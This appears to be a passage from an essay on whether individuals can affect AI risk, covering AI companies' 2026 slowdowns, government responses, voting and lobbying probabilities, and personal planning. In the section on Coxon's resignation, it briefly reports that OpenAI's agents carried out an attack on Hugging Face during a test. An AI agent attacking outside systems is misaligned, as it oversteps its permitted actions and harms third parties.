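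A slowdown might therefore use up less of the lead than Alexander feared. If 16 times the computing power (four doublings) is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. By that rough conversion, American companies could give up half their computing power and lose about three months of a seven-month lead. If they instead kept building at the same speed but waited longer to release each new model, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from it, and their lead over those developers might not shrink at all.

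All of these figures are uncertain. Chinese developers seem to be closest to American ones in software engineering, which matters most for automating AI research. American companies are also getting better at preventing copying. That could lengthen their lead, but Chinese developers would also lose less when American companies hold models back, because they could copy less from released models anyway.

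Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States could slow down without an agreement with China. Even a comfortable lead may therefore be too short. The numbers weaken the race argument against a delay of some months, but do little to weaken it against a delay of many years.

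### Technologies that people have held back

Grace thinks the idea that technology follows a path the world must take is mistaken, and that people regularly hold back valuable technologies out of concern for safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, geoengineering, genetically modified food and much medical research. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Her list is useful mainly as a source of cases, which differ greatly in who stopped what and how much they gave up by doing so.

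Scientists themselves halted some of the early work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes. Months later, in February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with safety rules but kept a ban on the riskiest work. The way people did the work changed lastingly, but the field recovered quickly, and by 1982 companies were selling human insulin made by bacteria. The halt was relatively easy to arrange because the researchers were few, knew one another and depended largely on public funding.

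Restraint has lasted much longer with human cloning. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in 1997, and almost thirty years later nobody has produced convincing evidence of a cloned person. Dozens of countries have banned the practice, though there is no binding global treaty. Grace makes a similar point about editing the genes of human embryos, which countries barely pursue even though it might make them more competitive. When a scientist in China edited babies' genes, a court there sent him to prison. But competition in both cases is weak, in Dafoe's terms, because a country would wait about twenty years for the cloned or edited children to grow up, and a company that declines to clone or edit people doesn't go bankrupt.

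Military competition over biological weapons was real. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned the weapons altogether but included no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge programme until the early 1990s. Most countries have nevertheless not pursued them, perhaps partly because such weapons are hard to control and the great powers already had nuclear ones. Grace herself wonders whether biological weapons "just aren't useful".

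Some rich countries turned away from nuclear power despite its obvious economic value. Between the late 1970s and 2013, no American company started building a reactor that it later finished. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Fear of accidents was one reason, but high construction costs and cheap alternatives also mattered. Meanwhile, France came to get most of its electricity from nuclear power, and China is still building reactors. Restraint in some countries didn't stop the technology worldwide, and those countries could burn coal or gas instead.

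These cases show that people sometimes hold back a useful technology. They are weaker evidence about AI, because people gave up less by holding back these technologies. Neither cloning nor recombinant DNA promised its first user a decisive advantage over everyone else, and none of the technologies attracted as much private money as AI. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Grace's list also includes only successes, so it can't show how often attempts at restraint fail.

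AI looks easier to restrain than biotechnology in one respect. Training the most advanced systems takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, which are harder to hide than a small biological laboratory. Governments can restrict chip sales and find out who has the chips, and several of the measures Grace suggests work this way.

Many people who worry about AI object that a delay could backfire. While companies hold off training a large model, chips keep improving and researchers keep having ideas, so progress may jump when training resumes. This problem is more serious if the pause limits only one kind of training, because other research continues. Limiting computing power for research also slows the development of new ideas.

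### What companies did in 2026

By mid-August, the most advanced AI development was "sort of paused", according to Siegler (2026) in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, although no formal agreement existed. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September, within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace for their models. The occasion was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

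AI companies then showed some restraint. In September, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to concentrate on safety, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also put off a release planned for October. Anthropic held back on its own within ten months of dropping a promise to pause. On 30 November it announced that it had moved the start of training for its next large model from November to January at the earliest. It also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later ones more capable.

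Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is skeptical of Anthropic's training delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training starts. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing products, including two on 9 November, ten days before it went public. The post concedes that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had already told investors of the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is little evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Still, a strict version of the race argument would predict that investors would punish the company for the delay, and they evidently didn't.

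It is harder to tell who caused the change. Employees of AI companies had made the same demand in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Siegler was already discussing the idea in August. Their employers then adopted the phrase. But Amodei gives his own reasons, including that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and OpenAI shelved its release after its own tests. The letter is good evidence that many insiders wanted a slower pace, but weaker evidence that the pauses would not have happened without them.

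Amodei describes one way employees do have influence together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He has an obvious motive for telling this story, since it justifies running a leading AI company. Still, it is plausible that companies competing for scarce experts notice why they lose them.

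To address the problem of trust, OpenAI's statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, which would rise as safety methods improve. The company argues that without shared standards, a laboratory that slows down can't know whether the others are doing the same. This is the difficulty in the second version of the table, where each developer would hold back if it could be sure its rival would too. But the proposal does little to solve it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it doesn't give a first limit, name anyone to verify compliance or set a penalty for breaking the rules.

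### What governments did

The United States government has mostly refused to help. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the president said all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". Congress was divided and inactive, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought major safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that in October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America in the lead. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary.

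At the end of September, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. The two sides have since met again. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report from early December, says that the companies promised to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Trump still said that nobody can hold AI back.

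Individual states have gone further. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI. Rules like these can change how companies work, but companies can also comply formally without changing their practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate policy of its own.

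The evidence from abroad is mixed. China has called American appeals for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Yet the Chinese and American governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline gives them a channel they would need for any agreement to slow AI down, though it doesn't slow AI down itself.

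### What people can and can't yet change

The clearest results so far are changes in how companies build AI. Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with almost the same access as employees, OpenAI made the same promise, and the accord then recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because of trade secrets, but even partial access is a change. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making its models more capable to making them safer, and is moving more than 100 others. These figures come from Anthropic, so outsiders can't yet say how much safer its systems have become.

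Delay is also possible, but the delays so far are small. Lifland used his group's model of AI progress to estimate how much time some of Amodei's measures would gain. The most ambitious measure is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. The figures below are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
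| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement of Anthropic's next model delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research in the meantime, which makes up for some of the lost time. His group campaigns for stronger measures, so it has some reason to find these inadequate. But under the same model, the 60 to 90 day rule would gain months, and a few months could be valuable if researchers used them well.

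Nobody has shown that people can stop AI. Both companies that proposed limits in November intend to keep building it, and Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Only the claim that stopping is infeasible supports premise 2, since stopping could be undesirable but still possible. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, the obstacle is trust, which governments can work on with inspections. Otherwise, the people building AI would first have to change their minds about its dangers or its benefits.

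Lifland still favours a pause followed by an international agreement. He thinks that if the United States stopped its AI research and development first, it would gain time and show China that it was serious. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. His plan needs a willing government, and in December 2026 the American president didn't want it. That is a real obstacle, but it is a political decision that later ones can reverse.

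Premise 2 is therefore false about how companies build AI and about short delays. It may be true about stopping AI for good, though the evidence for that comes from the choices of a few governments and companies over less than a year. Someone who feels helpless because nobody can stop AI may well be right that nobody can, but wrong to conclude that people can't make it safer or give themselves a little more time to prepare.

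## What one person can contribute

According to Premise 3, people can change the course of AI together, as they have in a few modest ways, but no one person's part counts. Someone who says "my part makes no difference" may mean that the result would be the same without them, or that it would almost certainly be the same, with a small chance of being very different. The effort has no benefit in the first case, but it may be worthwhile in the second, depending on how small the chance is and how much is at stake.

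### The chance that one vote decides an election

Researchers have studied this question most closely for voting. One vote decides a US presidential election only if the voter's state would otherwise be tied and that state's electoral votes settle the national result. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance of this for the 2008 election. They started from state forecasts based on polls up to 24 October and simulated the election 10,000 times, letting the states swing together as they do in reality. For each state, they counted how often its electoral votes were needed for victory, then used only those simulations to calculate the chance of an exact tie in the state.

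Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that one vote is decisive. California had an 18% chance of being needed, but it has so many voters that its chance of a tie in that case was only 1 in 100 million. New Hampshire had a less than 1% chance of being needed, but its chance of a tie in that case was about 1 in 70,000. Voters in New Hampshire, New Mexico, Virginia and Colorado had the most influence, each with about a 1 in 10 million chance of casting the decisive vote. The national average was 1 in 60 million, and the chance in safe states such as New York was closer to 1 in a billion. Before the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) put the chance at 1 in 2 million in Nevada, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania.

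Gelman and colleagues argue that a single vote can decide an election, against the objection that such a close result would lead to a recount. They use a model with a grey area of disputed ballots, in which each extra vote slightly improves a candidate's chance of winning the dispute. These improvements add up to roughly the chance of breaking an exact tie.

Gelman and colleagues compare a vote to a lottery ticket whose prize goes to the whole country. Suppose, for illustration, that the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. A vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of being decisive is then worth $3,000 to the country, an average vote (1 in 60 million) is worth $500, and a vote with a 1 in a billion chance is worth $30. Gelman and colleagues think people in safe states need some other reason to vote, though on these figures even $30 might justify a short walk to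 the polling station. This assumes the voter is right about which candidate is better.

Voting can be worthwhile even in a large country. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) presents a proof by Toby Ord for single-level elections, meaning those without an electoral college. If the result isn't a foregone conclusion and the forecast has a single peak, the chance of casting the decisive vote can't be much below one divided by the number of voters. In a larger country, each vote is less likely to decide the result, but the result affects more people. Voting is therefore worthwhile roughly when the average citizen would gain more from the better candidate winning than the voter loses by voting.

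### What calls to a legislator achieve

A legislature has far fewer voters than a country, so a citizen who can influence a legislator may have a better chance of changing a law. Daniel Bergan and Rick Cole tested whether citizens can do this in a field experiment, *Call Your Legislator*. In 2011, a coalition in Michigan was campaigning for a bill to make public schools adopt anti-bullying policies. The researchers randomly assigned state legislators to a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents, or to no calls (Bergan 2015). A consulting firm rang constituents, described the bill, asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it, and immediately connected those who agreed.

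Legislators in the groups assigned to get calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those in the control group. Because the assignment was random, the difference is unlikely to reflect existing support for the bill. The effect did not detectably vary with the number of calls. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely on most issues that a few calls may be enough.

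This is encouraging for someone calling about a neglected bill, but much less so for the sixty-fifth caller. It doesn't show the effect of a single call, since the smallest target was 22 calls. Winning over a legislator also changes the law only if the vote is close. *Writing Your Representatives* tries to account for this in a model based on several kinds of evidence, all of which its author considers weak. It estimates that changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in the US Congress. If that is roughly right, a message in Michigan is several hundred times more likely to be decisive than a swing-state vote was in the 2008 presidential election, though it would decide one state law rather than the presidency.

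Bergan warns that Michigan's anti-bullying bill got little press coverage and that the parties had no clear positions on it. He expects calls to legislators to have smaller effects on better-known and more divisive issues. A technical state bill on how companies report AI incidents might resemble the Michigan bill, but a national pause, which the president has publicly rejected, does not.

### Average effects and individual effects

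An election has a known threshold, but in many joint efforts nobody knows how many people are needed, and philosophers disagree about what one person can then expect to achieve. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise, but every twenty-fifth customer causes them to raise 25 more. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more, so the expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken after every sale.

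If it takes *n* people to produce an effect of size *B*, and each has a 1 in *n* chance of triggering it, each person's expected effect is *B*/*n*. Kagan concludes that in such cases, people who say their own act makes no difference are mistaking a small chance for no chance.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that the chance usually isn't 1 in *n*, because people know something about how close they are to the threshold. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, a customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts to be printed, so each purchase should add about one shirt on average. But there is almost no chance that sales will reach exactly 18,001, so the expected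 effect is practically zero. Richard's unsold shirts act as a buffer. Budolfson argues that real supply chains also have buffers, and that even small ones can absorb one person's choice if they are reliable.

His objection defeats the general rule that each person's expected effect equals the average, but it doesn't show that one person's effect is always smaller. Kagan also imagines a light above the butcher's counter that turns yellow once 24 chickens have been sold. A customer who sees the yellow light knows that buying a chicken will cause the butcher to order 25 more, so her expected effect is 25 times the average. A person's expected effect therefore depends on the distance to the threshold and how well people know it.

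In politics, people can often find out whether one more supporter would matter. An extra supporter changes nothing when a bill has overwhelming support or hardly any, but when the sponsors are one vote short in committee, a constituent of an undecided member could affect the outcome. One more advocate of permanently stopping AI probably has much less than the average effect at present, because the governments involved are so far from agreeing to it. Extra pressure on companies to give outside evaluators access may have more effect, because they have already promised it and only partly delivered.

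### Helping without making the difference

Suppose a bill passes by forty votes after a long campaign. No single campaigner made the difference, but it would be odd to say that none of them helped. The philosopher Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it, provided that it isn't superfluous.

*The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) sets out two conditions for one person's action to help bring about a collective result. When the person acts, it must be possible that the result will fail to occur partly because too few people act, and possible that it will occur partly because enough people do. In one example, passengers on a sinking ship scoop out water with buckets. If automatic pumps are certain to start in time, the scooping is superfluous, even if the passengers save the ship before the pumps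 start. Without the pumps, each passenger can help, even if the ship would have stayed afloat with one fewer bucketful removed.

Nefsky's view gives people a reason to join a campaign whose outcome is open, but it leaves unclear how strong that reason is. She criticises expected-value accounts because the reasons they provide are sometimes so weak that a minor convenience outweighs them. Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails by the same standard.

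The strength of a reason to contribute matters because people have to choose where to put their effort. Someone with a free evening could lobby a legislator, get out the vote in a tight race or argue with hostile strangers on social media, and any of these might help. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, argue that any plausible account must make the reason to contribute proportional to the expected benefit. They therefore recommend organising, lobbying and campaigning in close elections over arguing on social media. Their view seems right for deciding what to do next, but Nefsky's is still useful afterwards, because it explains why campaigners who won by forty votes didn't waste their time.

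### An illustrative campaign

In an example with invented figures, 10,000 campaigners together raise a bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. If the bill passes, it cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, so the campaign saves 0.10 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives in expectation, an average of 80 per campaigner.

The bill might also backfire. If it is 60% likely to help and 40% likely to do equal harm, the average falls to (0.6 − 0.4) × 80 = 16. The table shows how other changes affect the result.

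| Assumptions | Expected lives saved per campaigner |
| --- | --- |
| The bill is certain to help | 80 |
| 60% likely to help, 40% to harm | 16 |
| 55% likely to help, 45% to harm | 8 |
| 45% likely to help, 55% to harm | −8 |
| 60/40, and the campaign raises the chance of passing by only 1 point | 1.6 |
| 60/40, and an extra campaigner adds only a tenth of the average | 1.6 |
| 60/40, and the bill changes the risk by only 0.001 point | 0.16 |
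| 60/40, with the last three changes combined | 0.0016 |

The result is large mainly because 8 billion is large, and 8 billion is the only figure in the calculation that anyone knows well. The least certain figure is the bill's effect on the risk. Nobody has data on how much a law reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, so reasonable guesses could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

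The other figures can make the result smaller, but only the probability that the bill helps can make it negative. Campaigners also have good reason to be choosy about which bill they support, since one that is 80% likely to help would be worth 48 lives per campaigner instead of 16. Someone who is clueless about the bill, in the sense discussed earlier, can't put a number on this probability.

Kagan would object to calling the average a campaigner's own effect. Suppose five people rescue 25 others when four rescuers would have been enough. Dividing the lives saved equally credits each rescuer with five, though the fifth rescuer added nothing and might have saved someone else elsewhere. Each campaigner's own expected effect is 80 lives only if every campaigner adds equally to the bill's chances. In the Michigan experiment, 65 calls did no more than 22, which suggests that later campaigners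 may add much less.

### Tiny chances of vast stakes

If the bill is certain to help and all campaigners contribute equally, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding whether it passes. The bill has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, so each campaigner has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing it. That is lower than the average American's chance of deciding the 2008 election. The campaigner will almost certainly save nobody, and the figure of 80 comes entirely from the remote possibility of saving everyone.

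Many people think it is a mistake to base your whole life on a calculation like this. Someone who always followed such calculations would have to give up their job, savings and friendships for any cause whose supporters described a large enough disaster, and switch causes whenever others described a larger one. Philosophers call this fanaticism. If the stakes are infinite, the method can fail completely, and Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* gives this as one reason why expected value can't solve every collective action problem.

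Very small probabilities are also very hard to estimate. For the District of Columbia, which votes overwhelmingly Democratic, Gelman and colleagues' estimate of the chance that one vote would be decisive depended almost entirely on which probability distribution they used. A normal distribution gave about 5 in 10<sup>85</sup>, and one that gives more weight to surprising results gave 2 in 10<sup>12</sup>. For Ohio, where the race was close, the choice hardly mattered. Estimates of the chance that one person averts an AI catastrophe are probably more like the estimate for the District of Columbia.

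Still, the campaigner's chance is so small partly because the example divides a larger chance among 10,000 people. Together they have a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which they would lose if each dismissed their own part as negligible. Under a rule of ignoring every chance below 1 in a million, no American in 2008 would have had a reason to vote in order to affect who became president.

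The size of the sacrifice matters too. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table, 625 campaigners would together save one life in expectation. That could justify each of them giving up an evening, but hardly a career. The objection to fanaticism is therefore a strong argument against giving up one's whole life on the basis of speculative figures, but a weak one against doing a modest share of a joint effort.

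### What different positions allow

An official may have far more influence over a decision than a campaigner. Suppose the bill in the example has a 50% chance of passing and is certain to help if it does, and one clause provides a tenth of its benefit. The clause is worth 400,000 lives in expectation. If the official who drafts it makes it 10% more effective than a colleague would have, she saves 40,000 lives in expectation, 500 times a campaigner's 80. But few officials draft such a clause, and politicians can delete it.

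Researchers at AI companies know things that outsiders don't, and companies compete to hire them. They can argue for safer practices from inside or refuse to do certain work. They could have a large effect on the world, but they also face more doubt than most people about whether that effect is good, because the same research may make AI both safer and more capable.

A journalist can reach many people but usually changes each reader's mind only slightly, if at all. Her influence is probably greatest when she uncovers something that a company or government has to answer for. An article that repeats familiar warnings adds little if ten similar ones appear the same week.

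Ordinary citizens have the least influence per act, but they can recruit others. Gelman and colleagues calculated that 1,000 extra voters for one side in New Mexico would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of swinging the 2008 election. If fifty volunteers had each found twenty of those voters, each volunteer's share of that chance would have been 1 in 300,000, more than thirty times the chance that a single vote there would have swung the election. Citizens can also act where few others do, for example by calling legislators about an obscure state bill.

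### When someone else would do it

People who build AI often excuse their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't, and people who feel helpless often dismiss what they could contribute for the same reason. In both cases, the relevant comparison is between what happens if the person acts and what happens if they don't, including what others would do instead.

If a hundred qualified people apply for one job in AI policy, the person who gets it contributes only what they do better than the next applicant would have. The next applicant will probably do something else useful, which reduces the difference further. Where employers struggle to fill a position, a new recruit adds much more. A campaign that accepts every volunteer has no next applicant, so if one volunteer stays at home, their work may not get done. Being replaceable therefore reduces the influence of people in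 sought-after jobs more than that of volunteers. The official's large advantage in the example already allows for a good replacement.

The argument can also mislead a whole group. If everyone at a meeting assumes that somebody else will write to the legislator, nobody writes. Each person needs some evidence that others will write before relying on them to do it.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, objected to this reasoning in his colleagues when he resigned in September 2026. According to the Turkish translation of his statement in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he said people at Anthropic understand the risks but believe they have to build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. He asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it is happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

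His colleagues might be right that a less careful company would take Anthropic's place if it stopped, but one researcher leaving has a different effect. It delays the work very little if Anthropic hires an equally good replacement within a month, and more if skilled people are scarce or several leave together. Someone who leaves can also do what their replacement probably won't, such as telling the public why they left.

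### People whose actions had visible effects

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had joined Anthropic earlier in the year partly because of its reputation for safety. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving, and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He conceded that his resignation wouldn't slow the race on its own, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, and presented himself as one more voice from inside the industry.

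Coxon's clearest effect was a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. He also put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. Because Hubinger was answering Coxon directly, it is reasonable to credit Coxon with prompting this public admission from a senior employee.

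It is much harder to credit Coxon with the slowdown. Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after the resignation, but he had already signed the employees' letter in July. Coxon said that agreements between American companies had become more feasible because of warnings such as the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. His resignation may have added some pressure, but the companies had other reasons to act, and nobody can observe what they would have done if he had stayed.

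When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares. After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on these agreements for Vox that May, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it would not take back their shares. This took both a former employee willing to lose money and a journalist able to publish the story, and it did not change OpenAI's work on AI.

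People hear about cases like these because something happened, so the cases are a poor guide to what most people can expect. Several researchers have left OpenAI and other companies over similar worries, recently and in earlier years, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Estimating the effect of resigning would require counting all of them, as well as those who left without a public statement and those who argued for changes inside and lost. Coxon and Kokotajlo also had expertise and inside knowledge that most people lack.

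But the typical result can be misleading too. Suppose that a hundred researchers resign, and one resignation causes a company to delay a dangerous model by a hundred days while the other 99 change nothing. The average effect is a one-day delay per resignation, though none of the researchers could have known beforehand whose resignation would matter. People who look only at the famous case will expect far too much from resigning, but they would be wrong to conclude from the typical case that it is pointless.

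School maths gave bethhw, the content writer, good reason to think she wouldn't solve the alignment problem, but much weaker reason to think she could do nothing. A state campaign that needs a dull bill explained clearly could use a writer, and might have trouble finding another.

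## Planning a life under expected upheaval

Premise 4 is that someone who expects transformative AI can't plan their own life. Nobody can make detailed plans for a world they can't picture, but most decisions don't require detailed plans. A person deciding whether to pay into a pension only has to judge whether paying in is better than spending the money, given the futures they think possible. Giving up on planning would be justified only if no choice looked better than any other.

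### What people say they have changed

In December 2025, a university student who works on AI safety described his life in *Turning 20 in the Probable Pre-Apocalypse* (Mahajan, 2025). He had stopped going to lectures because he could no longer justify the time. He wished he lived in a period when he could predict what his thirties would be like, or at least whether he would reach them. A fifteen-year-old replied that they didn't know whether to prepare for exams that might be irrelevant in five years. A 24-year-old software engineer had tried to plan a career around AI but kept choosing things they would have studied anyway, and settled for working on whatever interested them while they still could.

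Pensions come up often. Tobes (2024), in *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, recalls a party in London in 2022 at which an alignment researcher said that nobody at his workplace paid in more than the minimum, because they all doubted they would need the money. When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers replied that they were still saving. One regretted every contribution after a week when Google and OpenAI announced new models. Another suggested that people working to prevent global catastrophes should think of their pension as a performance bonus.

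The same expectation has led people to opposite decisions. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a LessWrong discussion from 2022, one person had cut their retirement contributions because they couldn't touch the money for almost four decades. Another kept saving to retire early because a nest egg made them less anxious. But they also planned a trip to Thailand, and decided against a mouth guard for their teeth grinding because the worst damage would come later. A newly qualified doctor in India ruled out specialist training that would take more than ten years, preferred psychiatry to radiology because machines seemed likely to take over psychiatry later, and hoped to emigrate to a country rich enough to support its citizens if jobs disappeared. A parent whose daughters wanted to be an artist and a teacher thought a lot about their prospects, but mostly did nothing and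 encouraged them anyway.

These accounts can't show how common such changes are. People who had changed nothing had less reason to post, and the forums attract people who already worry about AI. One participant in the 2022 discussion said that most sceptics don't argue about timelines because they are getting on with their lives.

### Planning for the futures one can affect

Mahajan's essay troubled Boaz Barak, a computer science professor who works on alignment at OpenAI. In his response, *You will be OK*, he argues that someone facing a probability X of a doom they can't control should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. He says Americans and Russians did this during the Cold War, going about their lives despite a real chance of nuclear war. He thinks companies and societies should worry about a catastrophe unless its probability is practically zero, but that individuals should spend most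 of their time not worrying about it unless its probability is practically one.

Expected value supports part of this argument. If doom would be equally bad whatever the person chose, the risk of it lowers the value of every long-term plan in the same way and can't change which is best. Someone choosing between nursing and teaching, for example, should pick the career that would suit them better if the world goes on, whether the chance of doom is 5% or 50%. The investor Peter Thiel, quoted in *How to plan for a radically uncertain future*, similarly observes that people who invest for the apocalypse miss opportunities if it doesn't come and have nothing left to buy if it does.

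But the value of X does matter when one option brings its benefits earlier than the other. A holiday this summer is enjoyable even if disaster strikes in ten years, but a pension contribution would be wasted. Barak's rule works well for choosing between two long-term plans, but less well for choosing between the present and the future.

Some commenters thought Barak was too quick to dismiss risks. One pointed out that people avoid smoking and dangerous sports although most smokers don't die of lung cancer and most climbers don't fall, and argued that a risk is worth some thought unless it is well below 1%. Barak replied that he also recommends sensible precautions, such as seat belts, where people have some control. How much control they have remains in dispute. An individual may be unable to prepare for extinction, but the same commenter noted that in a very unequal future, a person's fate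 might depend heavily on what they do now. Another thought simple preparations would have greatly improved people's chances of surviving a nuclear war, while others doubted this because supply chains might collapse or crops might fail.

A deeper objection came from an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. Young people who enter a bad economy can accept the likely outcomes and make small improvements, but those who think about AI can't rule out either very little automation or almost total automation, and the experts they would normally trust disagree. "The uncertainty is not a comfort; it's the heart of the problem," the commenter wrote. Rich people can bet on several futures at once, for example by investing in both chip makers and ordinary companies, but most young people don't have the money.

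Barak at first took this to be about surviving catastrophe and said he wasn't building a bunker. He also expected that AI would leave nearly everyone well off or nearly everyone badly off. If so, hedging matters less, because a bad personal bet would leave few people behind. After further explanation, he conceded that he had addressed only part of what people worry about, and perhaps not the most important part. The objection shows why advice to think positively can fail to address people's worries. It doesn't show that planning is useless, since someone who can't afford many bets has more reason to avoid an expensive one.

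Other commenters objected to Barak's position. One young reader said that Barak has savings and works for a company that stands to gain from AI, and compared him to a man on a hill telling a seaside village that it will be fine as a tsunami approaches. The institute's employee was harsher, accusing him of making millions from what could be humanity's biggest mistake. Barak acknowledged that he is financially comfortable but replied that this would not protect him from human extinction.

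His job matters more for some of his claims than for others. In a note he added on 1 January 2026, he predicts that AI will most likely improve life about as much as life has improved since pre-industrial times. Readers have good reason to discount this prediction, because AI companies tend to hire optimists and he benefits if people believe it. He separately proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people should live from day to day as though they will be OK. Anyone can check his reasoning for that without trusting him, and it doesn't depend on the prediction being true.

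Zvi Mowshowitz gives similar advice from the opposite side of the debate. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he says AGI would very likely wipe out everything of value if people built it soon, yet he advises readers to keep living a normal life. He argues that a normal future could still happen, and that being unprepared for one is stressful long before it arrives. Living as if there were no tomorrow may be fun for a week or a month, but over several years it becomes empty and the bills come due. He also thinks people who stay healthy and solvent are better placed to help if they get the chance. Since a pessimist and an optimist recommend much the same thing, the advice probably doesn't depend on either forecast.

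### How much to save

Mowshowitz mentions that employees of the RAND Corporation, which planned American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they doubted they would live to need the money. The world survived, and they would have been glad of the savings. But that alone doesn't prove they were wrong, since saving less can be reasonable if the risk is high enough.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI will make a person's savings worthless within 30 years, either because everyone is dead or because everything is so plentiful that money no longer matters. If the risk is the same each year, it acts like an extra discount of about 1.2% a year on future money (0.988^30 ≈ 0.7). If the whole 30% falls within the next five years, the discount is about 7% a year for those years.

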